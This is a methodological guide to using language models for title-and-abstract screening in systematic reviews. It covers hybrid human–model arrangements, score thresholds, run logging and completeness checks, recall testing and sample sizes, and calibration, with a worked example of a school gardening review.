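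People who defend this arrangement point out that human screening misses studies too. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) reports results for otto-SR, a system that uses language models from search to analysis. Its screening recall was 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the usual two people. It also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which Bobrovitz equates to about 12 work-years. If those figures hold elsewhere, insisting on human screening would mean missing more studies and waiting far longer for the result.

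Sciurti and colleagues see a case for using the model as the first filter in extremely large searches and in rapid reviews, which accept some loss of completeness in return for speed. They add that human screening becomes more error-prone as the number of records grows. Without the model, a team that cannot read 100,000 records may have to narrow its search, which also loses studies.

The objection to this arrangement is that the model's errors become permanent. Sciurti and colleagues say it is fully reliable only if the model's recall is perfect. No team can establish that in advance, since even a model that found all 50 relevant records in the local test could have a true recall of 93%. Wang, Qasem and colleagues decided that neither of the models they tested on emergency care should exclude records alone.

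A filter that saves more work tends to miss more relevant studies. Of the three models that Looareesuwan and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 cut the workload most, by 76% to 99% depending on the review, and had the lowest recall. A model's errors can also be more systematic than a person's. A model that misreads a criterion may exclude every study of a certain kind.

Much of the disagreement is about how well people would have screened without the model. The invented model is clearly better than pairs of screeners with the 81.7% recall Bobrovitz reports, but clearly worse than pairs like those in the Gartlehner trial. A rapid review with one overworked screener may well gain from a lenient model filter. The case for such a filter is much weaker in a treatment guideline based on a dozen trials, where missing one trial could change the recommendation.

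### Sorting the records by score

A model that gives each record a score lets the team spend its reading time on the uncertain ones. The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon did this when updating three living reviews, which are reviews that a team regularly extends with new studies. The topics were depression prevention in schools, anxiety prevention in schools and the four-day school week. Trevino, in *Harnessing AI to accelerate screening in systematic reviews*, describes the bands:

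| Score | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | The software excludes the record |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | One person and the software |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Two people |
| Above 0.9 | The software keeps the record |

The software handled 37% of the new records alone. About a third needed one person, and almost a third needed two. In the invented review, those shares would mean roughly 3,300 records read once and 3,000 read twice, or 9,300 readings in total. This fits Trevino's estimate that the bands cut manual screening by about half.

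HEDCO set the bands by comparing scores with its own earlier decisions. In the depression review, a cut-off of 0.15 would have correctly excluded over 5,000 records, 42% of the total, and wrongly excluded 7. A cut-off of 0.1 could correctly exclude about 30% of the records across the three reviews and wrongly exclude almost none. Every study that HEDCO had finally judged eligible scored above 0.3.

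If a relevant record scores below 0.1, nobody sees it. Records between 0.1 and 0.3 have less protection than "one person and the software" suggests. If the software counts any low score as an exclusion, its decision always matches that of a person who excludes such a record, so this band effectively gets single screening. Wrongly keeping a record above 0.9 only means that somebody spends time reading the full text.

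Trevino reports a false exclusion rate of virtually zero, but her evidence is the comparison with past decisions, and she does not describe anyone reading the records that the software excluded during the update. The scores could also be less reliable on new records if the software had learned from the decisions that HEDCO used to set the bands.

HEDCO used DistillerSR, a commercial screening tool whose classifier learns from a team's earlier decisions. It suits living reviews well because they build up thousands of those decisions. A language model's scores may not spread out enough to form a middle band. When Sciurti and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate 21,116 records from 0 to 100 for a review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 all gave a recall of 99.7% and a specificity of about 13%. Hardly any records can have scored between 25 and 75, so two people assigned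 to that band would have had almost nothing to read.

### Letting unanimous decisions stand

A team can ask several models about each record and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt, instead of relying on one model's score. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) tried this in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, with three models on each of six sets of records. They accepted the answer when all three models agreed, and a person decided the remaining records.

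The models agreed on about four in five records, so in the invented review one person would read about 2,000 and the models would decide the other 8,000. Hilkenmeier and colleagues also want several people to label 10% to 20% of the records first, and to return to manual screening if the models do badly on those. They argue that the saving matters most for small or poorly funded groups, which may otherwise be unable to afford a systematic review.

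Among the records on which the three models agreed, recall ranged from 85% to 100%. In the worst set, the models wrongly excluded 15% of the relevant records they agreed on, and under this arrangement nobody would have checked those. Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that full agreement beat a majority vote on every measure. However, they scored the majority vote on all records and full agreement only on those where the models agreed, which leaves out the hardest records and would improve almost any screener's results.

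The danger is that the models miss the same relevant records. In the Cochrane data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 17 of the 26 that GPT-4o missed. Two models with 92% recall would both exclude only about 1 of the 200 relevant records if their errors were independent, but about 10 if their errors overlapped at that rate. A third model would reduce that number, though by less than if its errors were independent.

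A cheaper version is to ask one model several times. Hida and colleagues ran 12 models five times each on 518 papers from two software engineering reviews. Some models changed their answers between runs even though the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, was set to zero. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 (perfect agreement) for Llama 3.3 70B.

Hida and colleagues therefore propose automating a decision only if all the runs agree, sending every conflict to a person, and having people check a sample of the unanimous decisions. They did not test this rule. The sample matters because a misreading that the model repeats in every run produces no conflict. In their data, Llama 3.3 70B had the same accuracy in all five runs on the larger review, 66.8%, which is slightly worse than a program that excludes everything (67.6%).

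The human sample also has to come from records that could contain the errors being checked for. Eicher and da Silva had two models screen titles and abstracts and sent their disagreements to a person. A second person then labelled 221 more records, all from those already labelled "include". Checking that sample could reveal records that the models had wrongly kept, but not relevant abstracts that both models had excluded.

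### An extra check after two people

The most cautious arrangement keeps ordinary double screening and uses the model only to find what both people missed, so it saves no reading. In the invented review, two assistants with a recall of 0.78 and independent errors would make 20,000 readings between them and both exclude about 10 relevant records. The model would keep 9 of those 10, along with about 1,410 irrelevant records that both people had excluded. Somebody would have to re-read all of these roughly 1,420 records, of which about one in 160 would be relevant. If the two assistants were as good as the pairs in the Gartlehner trial, about one in 300 of the re-read records would be relevant. The person re-reading would also have to recognise relevant records that two people had already rejected.

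Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 in this role on 251 full texts for three orthopaedic topics. Two people screened every text, and a senior colleague settled all disagreements, both between the two people and between them and the model. GPT-5 found one eligible study that both people had missed. It also wrongly excluded two that they had kept, which would have done no harm in practice because they had already recorded their decision to keep them.

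The extra check found just one more study in 251 texts, but only 15 studies were eligible for that topic, and Vivekanantha and colleagues argue that missing even one of so few can make a meta-analysis misleading. The check therefore makes most sense for high-stakes reviews with few eligible studies. Full texts give a model far more information than abstracts do, so the result may not apply to title and abstract screening.

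Even with three screeners, some errors go undetected. The senior colleague did not review any text on which both people and GPT-5 agreed, so a study that all three wrongly excluded would count as a correct exclusion. GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 texts by screening titles and abstracts, so the two people never saw any eligible study that it excluded at that stage.

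## Setting up the model run and checking that its output is complete

All these arrangements assume that every record reaches the model and that every answer is matched to the right record. Either assumption can fail unnoticed. If a call to the model fails and the program leaves the decision blank, the record never goes to full-text reading and may look just like an exclusion in the results. If 2% of records are relevant, a run that loses 100 records will lose about two relevant ones.

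### Preparing the records

Reviewers export the search results from each database, usually as RIS files (a common format for references), and combine them. Many publications appear in more than one database, so a program then has to remove duplicates. The browser tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* gives each record a key and treats records with the same key as duplicates. The key is the PubMed number if there is one, otherwise the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), and otherwise the title in lower case without punctuation. Some duplicates can remain, because a copy with a PubMed number and a copy with only a DOI get different keys. Title matching can also wrongly merge a conference abstract with a later article of the same name. When a match is doubtful, it is safer to keep both records, because a wrong merge can remove a study, while a remaining duplicate adds one call to the model.

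Every remaining record needs an identifier that stays the same throughout the review. Figalová and colleagues used such identifiers to match the models' answers to the human decisions. A record's position in the file is not reliable enough, because one skipped row would shift every later answer onto the wrong record. Numbering that restarts from 1 for each run is also risky, because the same number can stand for two different records. The example code in Vembye's guide numbers both the 200 test records and, later, the full set from 1, but it also keeps an identifier from the reviewers' screening software, which is safer for matching.

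People should screen records without abstracts. Vembye removes these records before the run because they can distort the model's performance. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, add that such records need separate manual review. A team that removes them can easily forget to read them. Four of the first ten relevant records in Vembye's example data have no abstract. In the invented review, all 10,000 records have abstracts, to keep the arithmetic simple.

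### Turning the criteria into a prompt

The prompt should contain the review's inclusion and exclusion criteria. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested Llama 3 and Mistral Large using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 rose by about 8 percentage points when the prompt included these criteria, by about 5 when it included the review's title, and by less than 1 when it only explained that the task was screening for a review. These are older models. The result also does not show how many more relevant records they found, because F1 can rise from better precision alone.

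A language model can help write the prompt. Figalová and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn their screening manual into instructions, and the TiAb tool drafts a prompt from the review protocol for the reviewer to edit. Someone should compare such a draft with the protocol line by line, because a slightly narrowed criterion will affect every record.

Suppose the invented review asks whether school gardening programmes lead children to eat more vegetables. The prompt could be:

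> You are screening records for a systematic review of whether school gardening programmes lead children to eat more vegetables. Use only the title and abstract.
>
> 1. Are the participants children aged 5 to 12?
> 2. Do they take part in a gardening programme at school?
> 3. Does the study compare them with children who do not take part?
>
> Answer each question "yes", "no" or "unclear". Answer "no" only if the title or abstract contradicts the criterion. If the information is missing, answer "unclear".
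>
> Decide "exclude" if any answer is "no". Otherwise, decide "unclear" if any answer is "unclear" and "include" if all three are "yes".
>
> Return the record's identifier, the three answers, the decision, the probability from 0 to 1 that the study meets all three criteria, and the words in the record that support any "no".

The program adds one record, R04817, with the title "A vegetable garden in four primary schools". The abstract reads: "Pupils aged 8 to 10 grew vegetables at school for two terms. We measured how many vegetables they ate at lunch before and after the programme." The model returns:

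```
{"id": "R04817", "children": "yes", "gardening": "yes",
 "comparison": "unclear", "decision": "unclear",
 "probability": 0.4, "quote": ""}
```

The abstract mentions no comparison group but does not rule one out. If the model could answer only "include" or "exclude", it would have to guess. Here it can answer "unclear", so the program keeps the record and somebody will look for the comparison group in the full text.

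*AI Screening Tools in R for Systematic Reviewing* (Vembye and Olsen, 2026) explains that AIscreenR also counts uncertain answers as inclusions. The model returns 1 for inclusion, 0 for exclusion and 1.1 for uncertainty. AIscreenR collects these answers through function calling, an API feature that lets a program specify the fields the model must fill in, which makes the answers more consistent than free text.

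Borderline records can make up a large share of the relevant ones. In *AISysRev*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026) tried their screening tool on 137 papers for a review of time pressure in software engineering. Thirteen papers deserved full-text reading, and seven of those were borderline because their abstracts only hinted at evidence on time pressure. One of the seven, about hackathons, mentioned time pressure among its findings, but the models often excluded it.

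A model may not follow an instruction to keep doubtful records. *TiAb Review Plugin* reports tests of several models on 1,993 records about animal models of depression, all with a prompt that said to include a record when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 96.1% of the relevant records, but the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found only 88.9%. Both gave each record a probability of inclusion, and the tool kept records at 0.5 or above. Lowering that threshold to 0.05 raised the newer model's recall to 97.5% but reduced its precision from 72% to 39%. A team that has stored the probabilities can change the threshold without rerunning the model.

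### One overall decision or an answer for each criterion

If the prompt asks only for an overall decision, the team can check whether that decision matches a person's but can't tell which criterion led to a wrong one. Suppose the model wrongly excludes four of the 50 relevant test records. If the model also gives an answer for each criterion, the team might see that three of the four failed on the comparison group and reword that question. A program can also check that each decision follows from the answers, since an "exclude" without a single "no" must be a mistake. If the team later drops a criterion, it can work out new decisions from the stored answers.

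Asking about each criterion in a separate call makes the judgements independent, but three criteria would require 30,000 calls instead of 10,000, so three times as many could fail. Deriving the decision from separate answers can also lower recall slightly, as it did in the software engineering benchmark.

The sample prompt is a compromise that covers all the criteria and the overall decision in one call. AISysRev also stores answers for each criterion and for the whole record, and for each of these it prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer, a rating from 1 to 7 and a probability. If the overall decision contradicts the answers on the criteria, it is safest to send the record to a person.

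### One record per call

When each record is sent to the model in a separate call, an answer can belong to only one record, and a failed call affects only that record. The model's decision also cannot depend on the other abstracts in the same file.

Sending several records per call sometimes gives higher recall than sending one. Fagerberg and colleagues sent 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack through APIs, in batches of 1 to 790, and repeated each test ten times. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the 93 relevant records when each call contained 200 records, but only 48% when it contained 400. GPT-5 failed to return a usable table at 400 records per call. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the relevant records with all 790 in one call.

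Two models found the smallest share of relevant records when given one record at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% this way and 98% in batches of 200, while GPT-5 found 95% this way and 97% to 99% in batches. Fagerberg and colleagues consider single-record calls inefficient and suggest studying batches of about 100. Their results come from one review with clear criteria, and they excluded runs that failed to produce a valid table even after retries, which may overstate how well the largest batches performed.

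A team can reasonably screen records in batches to reduce cost if it tests the chosen batch size on its own records and requires an identifier in every row of the output. The test should show any loss of recall. The output is still easier to check when each call contains only one record.

### Retrying failed calls and keeping a log

Calls to the model can fail for reasons such as an overloaded server or too many requests in a minute. According to Vembye and Olsen, AIscreenR tries each call up to 16 times by default, lists any remaining failures in a separate table and has a command to resend them. AISysRev uses exponential backoff, which means it waits longer after each failed attempt before trying again. If a record still has no valid answer after the last attempt, a person should read it, and the program must never record the missing answer as "exclude".

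Retries are for missing or malformed answers, not for answers the team disagrees with. Vembye notes that when reviewers send disputed exclusions to the model again, it changes some of them to inclusions. Adding those records to the full-text review does no harm, but counting them as successes in a test would overstate the model's performance.

For a large search, Vembye suggests running 1,000 to 2,000 records at a time. Each record is still sent to the model in a separate call, but the team can inspect the first batch before paying for the rest.

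The program should store the exact model version, the settings, the full prompt, the date and the raw answer for every call. Providers can replace a model at short notice. During Fagerberg and colleagues' four-week experiment in 2025, OpenAI withdrew from its chat interface two of the models they had first tested. The log should record the settings that took effect, which may differ from those the user specified. For example, AIscreenR omits top_p, a setting that limits how freely a model chooses its words, when it calls GPT-5 models, because they do not accept it.

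Software may change the model's raw answer before anybody sees it. AIscreenR turns 1.1 into 1, and AISysRev uses a library that automatically corrects formatting errors in the answers. If a decision looks odd, only the raw answer can show whether the model or the software produced it.

Reviewers who do not program can use the TiAb tool, which runs in the Chrome browser and keeps its log in Google Sheets. One sheet contains every decision by a person or a model, with the model's reasons and the passages it relied on. Another records each run's model, settings, prompt, criteria and threshold, and the number of records sent, included and excluded. Huotala and colleagues' tool exports a table of every model's decisions, overall and by criterion. AIscreenR stores the exact model version and date with each answer.

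### Checks that come before accuracy

Before anyone compares the model with the experts, a program can check four things:

- **The numbers add up.** Records kept, records excluded and records still without an answer must equal the number sent. In the invented run, 1,654 + 8,346 = 10,000.
- **Every identifier comes back exactly once.** The total can be right even if one record has two answers and another has none, so the program must compare the lists of identifiers as well as their lengths.
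- **Every answer is well formed.** The decision must be one of the allowed values and must follow from the answers on the criteria. Any words that the model quotes must appear in the record.
- **Repeated calls mostly agree.** The team sends a subset of records again with the same model, settings and prompt, and counts the changed decisions.

The invented team could make the repeated calls on its 2,500 labelled test records. It should count changed answers on the 50 relevant records separately, because agreement on thousands of obvious exclusions can hide them. If the team plans to combine repeated answers by voting, the same calls show how much the votes vary.

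A small trial run can expose most format errors with little effort. Figalová and colleagues first tried their prompt on 28 records to check whether the models processed every record, kept the identifiers and returned the right columns. They did not use these records to improve accuracy.

### Seven model runs on the same 1,131 records

Complete output can still contain poor decisions, as Figalová and colleagues found when they gave models the same records on gaze in different ways. They ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through the companies' web interfaces in March 2026. In some runs they uploaded all 1,131 records at once, and in others they uploaded twelve files of up to 100 records, each in a new conversation. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked through each file in groups of ten and waited for the word "next" after each group.

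The table compares the seven model runs with the review lead and the team of four assistants. Recall is the share of the 316 eligible studies that each found.

| Screener | Records kept | Eligible studies kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 477 | 262 | 82.9% |
| Four assistants | 509 | 260 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, separate files | 493 | 261 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, separate files, repeated | 509 | 262 | 82.9% |
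| GPT-5.4, groups of ten | 503 | 252 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 391 | 211 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate files | 641 | 265 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, separate files | 714 | 244 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 667 | 209 | 66.1% |

With separate files, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the human screeners. When it received everything at once, it found 50 fewer eligible studies, partly because it kept about 100 fewer records. In its all-at-once run, Gemini 3 kept 59% of all records but only 66% of the eligible studies. Keeping 59% of the records at random would have found almost as many, so strictness cannot explain its result. The outputs of both all-at-once runs were still structurally complete enough for the team to analyse.

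The smallest groups did not give the best recall either, though each conversation still grew to about 100 records. The run in groups of ten kept 13 of the 209 records that all four original procedures had excluded. The team reread those 13 abstracts and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have gone to full-text reading.

### Identical runs that keep different records

The two GPT-5.4 runs with separate files used the same prompt, files and order on consecutive days. They agreed on 91.7% of the records and disagreed on the other 94, of which 29 were eligible studies. The first run alone found 14 of these studies and the second alone found 15, so recall was almost identical. If relevant records in the invented review changed at the same rate, about 18 of the 200 would get a different decision in a second run, even if recall stayed at 92%.

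Repeating the run recovers some of these studies, but not the ones that the model consistently misses. The two runs together found 276 of the 316 eligible studies (87.3%). Both missed the other 40, but if their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 9. The review lead and the first GPT-5.4 run together found 307, close to the 310 found by the lead and the assistants, and the two pairs kept almost the same number of records. The assistants and GPT-5.4 together found 296. Pairs that include the lead have an advantage in this comparison because she alone judged which full texts were eligible.

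Figalová and colleagues did not test an API or send one record per conversation in any of their runs. They could not see the exact model version or rule out an unannounced update between the two days, so some of the variation may have come from the web service. Using an API with a fixed model version would remove some of that uncertainty, but answers might still vary, since Hida and colleagues saw them change between runs even at a temperature of zero.

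The study also cannot show that uploading everything at once lowered recall, because the team did not vary the models and methods independently. It covers a single review with difficult conceptual criteria, and the lead had already removed 4,160 records on their titles alone, which probably left a harder set than a normal search would. In the run with groups of ten, the model copied its decisions into spreadsheets at the end, and nobody checked every row against the decisions it had first displayed.

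### Time and burden

The review lead spent 19.6 hours screening the 1,131 records, or just over a minute on each. The assistants together spent 27.1 hours, excluding about three hours of training and calibration. The first GPT-5.4 run with separate files took about 75 minutes, including producing the spreadsheets, and needed an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Uploading everything at once needed a minute or two of attention. Working in groups of ten took more than two hours, with about an hour of attention. The team estimated the attention figures afterwards and had no comparable timings for Gemini.

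These savings can disappear when reviewers read the full texts. GPT-5.4 with separate files kept only 16 more records than the lead, but Gemini 3 kept 237 more. At the seven minutes per full text that Wang and colleagues cite, reading those 237 would take almost 28 hours, longer than the lead needed to screen all the records by hand.

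## Testing the model against expert decisions before the full run

In the local test of the invented review, the model keeps 46 of the 50 relevant records, a measured recall of 92%. How far the team can trust that figure depends on where the 50 records came from and whether anyone had already used them to improve the prompt.

### Labelling a random sample

The simplest test set is a random sample of the search results, taken after the team has removed duplicates. Two experts each screen the whole sample and note which criterion each excluded record failed. They finish before anyone looks at the model's answers. The notes take little extra time, and the team will need them to work out why the model's answers differed from the experts' decisions.

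Random sampling matters because the relevant studies a team already knows may be easier for a model to identify than the rest. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, tested eight language models on two psychiatric reviews. In the larger review, on symptoms that precede psychosis, one pair of models missed 25 of the 47 eligible studies published before 2010, but only 7 of the 24 later ones. The pair also missed 30 of the 55 eligible studies behind paywalls, but only 2 of the 16 that were free to read. Older abstracts were shorter, and Godhwani and Benrimoh suspect that some of the free papers were in the models' training data. A team that tested this pair on recent, freely available studies would have greatly overestimated its recall.

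At a prevalence of 2%, experts need to label about 2,500 records to find 50 relevant ones. The actual number varies by chance and would usually fall between 38 and 62. If they find too few, they can label more records, again chosen at random.

### How many relevant records a test needs

If the model finds 46 of 50 relevant records, the 95% interval for its true recall is about 81% to 97%. At those rates, it would wrongly exclude between 6 and 38 of the 200 relevant records in the full run. The 2,450 irrelevant records in the test set do not narrow this range.

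A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of high recall. If a model with a true recall of *r* misses records independently, its chance of finding all *n* relevant records is *rⁿ*. A model with a recall of 74% has a 5% chance of finding 10 out of 10, so a team that sees this result can be 95% confident only that recall exceeds about 74%. To show with the same confidence that recall exceeds 95%, the model must find 59 out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

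| Recall the team wants to show | Relevant records needed with no misses | Labels at 2% prevalence | Relevant records needed with one miss | Labels at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 11 | 550 | 18 | 900 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 1,450 | 46 | 2,300 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 2,950 | 93 | 4,650 |

With 50 relevant records, the hypothetical team could not show recall above 95% even if the model found them all. Very good models also tend to fail such strict tests. For example, a model with a true recall of 97% would find all 59 relevant records only about one time in six.

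### Separate records for tuning and testing

Few teams keep their first prompt. After reading the model's errors, they reword a criterion, try another model or move the threshold. This tuning makes the results on the tuning records better than they would be on other records, because the team keeps whichever version happened to suit the records it tuned on.

Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 85%, on the same 50 relevant records. If the prompts' errors were independent, there would be a 70% chance that at least one prompt found 46 or more. Real prompts share many errors, which reduces the effect, but a team that reports its best score will still tend to overstate recall.

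The remedy is to tune on one set of records, fix the prompt, model, settings and threshold, and then test once on another set. Splitting the 2,500 labels in half would leave about 25 relevant records for the test, and finding 23 of them would give a confidence interval for sensitivity of 75% to 98%. Reviewers usually do better to save the whole random sample for the test and tune on records that are easier to collect, such as studies from earlier reviews and irrelevant results from a trial search. These records may be unrepresentative, but tuning on them can still reveal a badly worded criterion.

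If the team rewords the prompt after reading the four missed records, it has used the 50 relevant records to tune the prompt. The team then needs to test the new prompt on newly labelled records.

### What an enriched sample can estimate

An enriched sample contains a larger share of relevant records than the search results do. Reviewers who have already found some relevant records can use one to reduce labelling. In his guide to AIscreenR, Vembye builds one from a review of FRIENDS, a programme for preventing anxiety in children. He randomly draws 50 records that the human reviewers had included and 150 that they had excluded, all with abstracts. He acknowledges that a team may not have 50 relevant records at this stage, and recommends finding at least 10 before building the test set.

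Because he sampled each group at random, his test can estimate recall and specificity, but not precision directly. The model kept 46 relevant records and 2 irrelevant ones, so 96% of what it kept was relevant, but at a prevalence of 2% the same recall and specificity would give a precision of only 58%. The later workload is also uncertain, because two errors in 150 irrelevant records are compatible with a specificity between 95.3% and 99.6%. In the invented review, that range would mean keeping about 40 to 460 irrelevant records.

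Sampling records by the model's decisions instead of the experts' distorts the measured recall. In *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery*, Nyyssölä, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) used two models to screen 3,233 records on finding anomalies in software logs. The models kept 569 and excluded 2,664. People then checked 193 records from each group, and the team reported a recall of 91%.

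That figure makes the screening look much safer than it was, because it gives the two groups equal weight although the excluded group was almost five times as large. The reported precision and recall imply that about 18 of the 193 excluded records in the sample were relevant. At that rate, the full excluded group would contain about 250 relevant records, and recall would be about 68% (58% to 77%, allowing for sampling error alone). Nyyssölä and colleagues wanted working software tools for a rapid review, so missing papers may have mattered less to them than it would in a treatment review.

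### Ten runs on the same 200 records

Vembye had GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, screen each of his 200 test records ten times. The table shows the results at each threshold.

| Runs that must include the record | Relevant records kept, of 50 | Recall | Irrelevant records kept, of 150 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 or 2 | 48 | 96% | 2 | 98.7% |
| At least 3 | 47 | 94% | 2 | 98.7% |
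| At least 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 46 | 92% | 2 | 98.7% |
| At least 8 | 44 | 88% | 2 | 98.7% |
| At least 9 | 42 | 84% | 2 | 98.7% |
| All 10 | 37 | 74% | 2 | 98.7% |

Eleven of the 50 relevant records received different decisions in different runs, and a single run would have found 90% of the 50 on average. The model made the same decision in every run on each of the 150 irrelevant records, always including two and never including the other 148. Vembye suggests keeping a record if even one run includes it, because in this test that rule finds more relevant records without lowering specificity.

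The 96% is probably slightly too high, because Vembye chose the threshold using the same records that produced this figure. The difference between 92% and 96% is also only two records. Being more lenient could also let in more irrelevant records. None of the 148 irrelevant records in the sample received a vote, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 2%, which could add up to about 200 irrelevant records to full-text screening in the invented review. A team would normally accept that to save even a few relevant records, but it should expect some extra reading.

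The same reasoning applies to a threshold on the model's stated probability. The team lists the scores of the relevant tuning records, sets the cut-off low enough to keep nearly all of them, counts the irrelevant records that also pass, and confirms the choice on the test set. Nyyssölä and colleagues instead sorted their records by the average probability from two models and put the cut-off at 0.90, where the curve began to fall steeply. The curve shows where the models become less confident, but without labels it cannot show how many relevant records lie below the cut-off.

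### Whether to require 75% or 95%

VIVE's benchmark scheme compares a model with typical human screeners and requires a recall above 75%, slightly below the average the group found for its student assistants. It is less demanding about specificity because Vembye argues that specificity matters less when recall is high. GPT-4o mini passes easily in the FRIENDS example. In 2024, Vembye reported a recall of 80% and a specificity of about 84% for GPT-4 in a review with complex criteria, which would also pass. A team can also use the scheme to monitor a model and stop using it if it no longer meets the benchmark after an update.

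Evaluations of screening software commonly use a target of 95% recall instead. GPT-4's 80% is far below that, and the 92% in the invented review is also below it.

The team can settle most of this dispute by deciding what job the model will do. Suppose the model has a recall of 75% and works as second screener beside an assistant with a recall of 78%. If a record is kept whenever either of them keeps it, and their errors are independent, their joint recall is 1 − 0.22 × 0.25, or 94.5%, and they miss 11 of the 200 relevant records. The same model screening alone would miss 50, and a model would need a recall of about 95% to do as well alone as the pair.

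A bar of 75% is therefore reasonable for a second screener but far too low for a model that excludes records by itself. Vembye likewise recommends against using the model as the only screener except as a last resort. Even for a second screener, 75% is safe only if the person and the model mostly miss different records.

The standard a model must meet also depends on who would otherwise have done the screening. Two researchers, each with a recall of 88%, would together miss about 3 of the 200 relevant records, while one such researcher and a model with a recall of 75% would miss 6. A team can measure its own screeners on the test records instead of relying on an average from other reviews, although this somewhat favours any screener who helped to settle the labels.

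Sampling error matters as much as the choice of bar. A model that finds 39 of 50 relevant records has a measured recall of 78%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 65% and 87%. For the team to be 95% confident that recall exceeds 75%, the model must find at least 43 of the 50. Vembye's minimum of 10 relevant records is slightly too small to meet his own bar with that confidence, because even if the model found all 10, the team could only be 95% confident that recall exceeds 74%.

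### How to measure score calibration

A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, among 1,000 records that it scores at 0.1, about 100 are relevant. With well-calibrated scores, a team could estimate the number of false exclusions by adding up the probabilities of the excluded records. A threshold works as long as most relevant records score higher than most irrelevant ones, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

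The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a relevant record and 0 for an irrelevant one. Here is a model's output for four records:

| Stated probability | Relevant? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.29, where zero is perfect. That is worse than giving every record a probability of 0.5, which would score 0.25. Most of the penalty comes from the second and third records, where the model was fairly confident and wrong.

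Low prevalence makes Brier scores look good. If 2% of the records are relevant, a program that gives every record a probability of zero scores 0.02 and finds none of them. A model's Brier score therefore needs to be compared with that program's score on the same records.

*Expected calibration error* measures the gap between confidence and accuracy more directly. The team groups the decisions by stated confidence, finds the share that were right in each group, and averages the gaps between confidence and that share, giving larger groups more weight. If the stated confidence for a group is 0.9 and 60% of its decisions are right, the gap is 0.3.

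### The OLIVER study and a second model as critic

OLIVER is a free screening program that prompts a model for a decision on each record and a confidence from 0 to 1. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested it on the 821 records of a review about smartphone and sensor data in mental health research and on the 7,741 records of the psychosis review. Human reviewers had sent 191 records to full-text reading in the first review and 659 in the second.

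Single models were often poorly calibrated. Their Brier scores against the human decisions ranged from 0.13 to 0.48 in the smaller review and from 0.21 to 0.66 in the larger one. In the larger review, GPT-4o mini had an expected calibration error of 0.68.

Godhwani and Benrimoh then paired the models as an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor screens a record, and the critic screens it again after seeing the actor's decision and confidence. The final confidence is the average of the two models' confidence. The table shows results for one pair under the rule that keeps a record if either model includes it. The last row adds a program that excludes everything with complete confidence.

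| Screener | Recall, smaller review | Brier score, smaller review | Recall, larger review | Brier score, larger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0.13 | 21% | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 0.22 | 15% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 nano | 81% | 0.28 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 Fast with GPT-5 nano as critic | 71% | 0.14 | 23% | 0.09 |
| Excluding every record | 0% | 0.23 | 0% | 0.09 |

Adding the critic greatly improved calibration over either model alone. Part of the gain may come from averaging, which evens out extreme values, although Godhwani and Benrimoh doubt that this explains all of it. In the smaller review, GPT-5 alone was about as well calibrated as the combination.

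The improvement in the larger review is less useful than it looks. The pair's Brier score of 0.09 is no better than that of a program that excludes everything, and the pair missed more than three quarters of the records that people had kept. Adding a second model also did not always raise recall. In the smaller review, GPT-5 nano alone kept 81% of the relevant records, but the pair kept only 71%, even though one vote was enough to keep a record. GPT-5 nano must have included fewer relevant records as a critic, perhaps because it was given Grok's answers.

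Godhwani and Benrimoh advise against relying on a single model's confidence. They propose using the actor and critic together as a second screener beside a person, whose decision to include a record would prevail. For most teams, stated confidence is mainly useful for ranking records and finding doubtful ones. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, suggest starting with records at 0.5 and working outwards in both directions. They found that models rarely gave exactly 0.5, but quite often gave 0.3 or 0.7.

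### Reading the disagreements

When the model excludes a record that human reviewers included, recall counts this as the model's error, but it isn't always one. In all ten runs, Vembye's model excluded a record that the human reviewers had included. The record describes a Japanese trial of a school programme against anxiety, with 74 children aged 8 and 9, and its abstract states that the programme drew on similar ones, including Fun FRIENDS. When Vembye ran the model again and asked for its reasoning, it answered that the study evaluated a different programme and only referred to Fun FRIENDS.

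Vembye finds the exclusion reasonable, since the question in the prompt was whether the study was about FRIENDS itself. If the reviewers agreed and changed the label, measured recall at the 40% threshold would rise from 92% (46 of 50) to 94% (46 of 49). But they may have meant to include adapted versions of the programme, in which case the prompt was too narrow. The model's explanation does not show which they intended. It also came from a separate run, so it may not describe how the model reached the ten earlier decisions.

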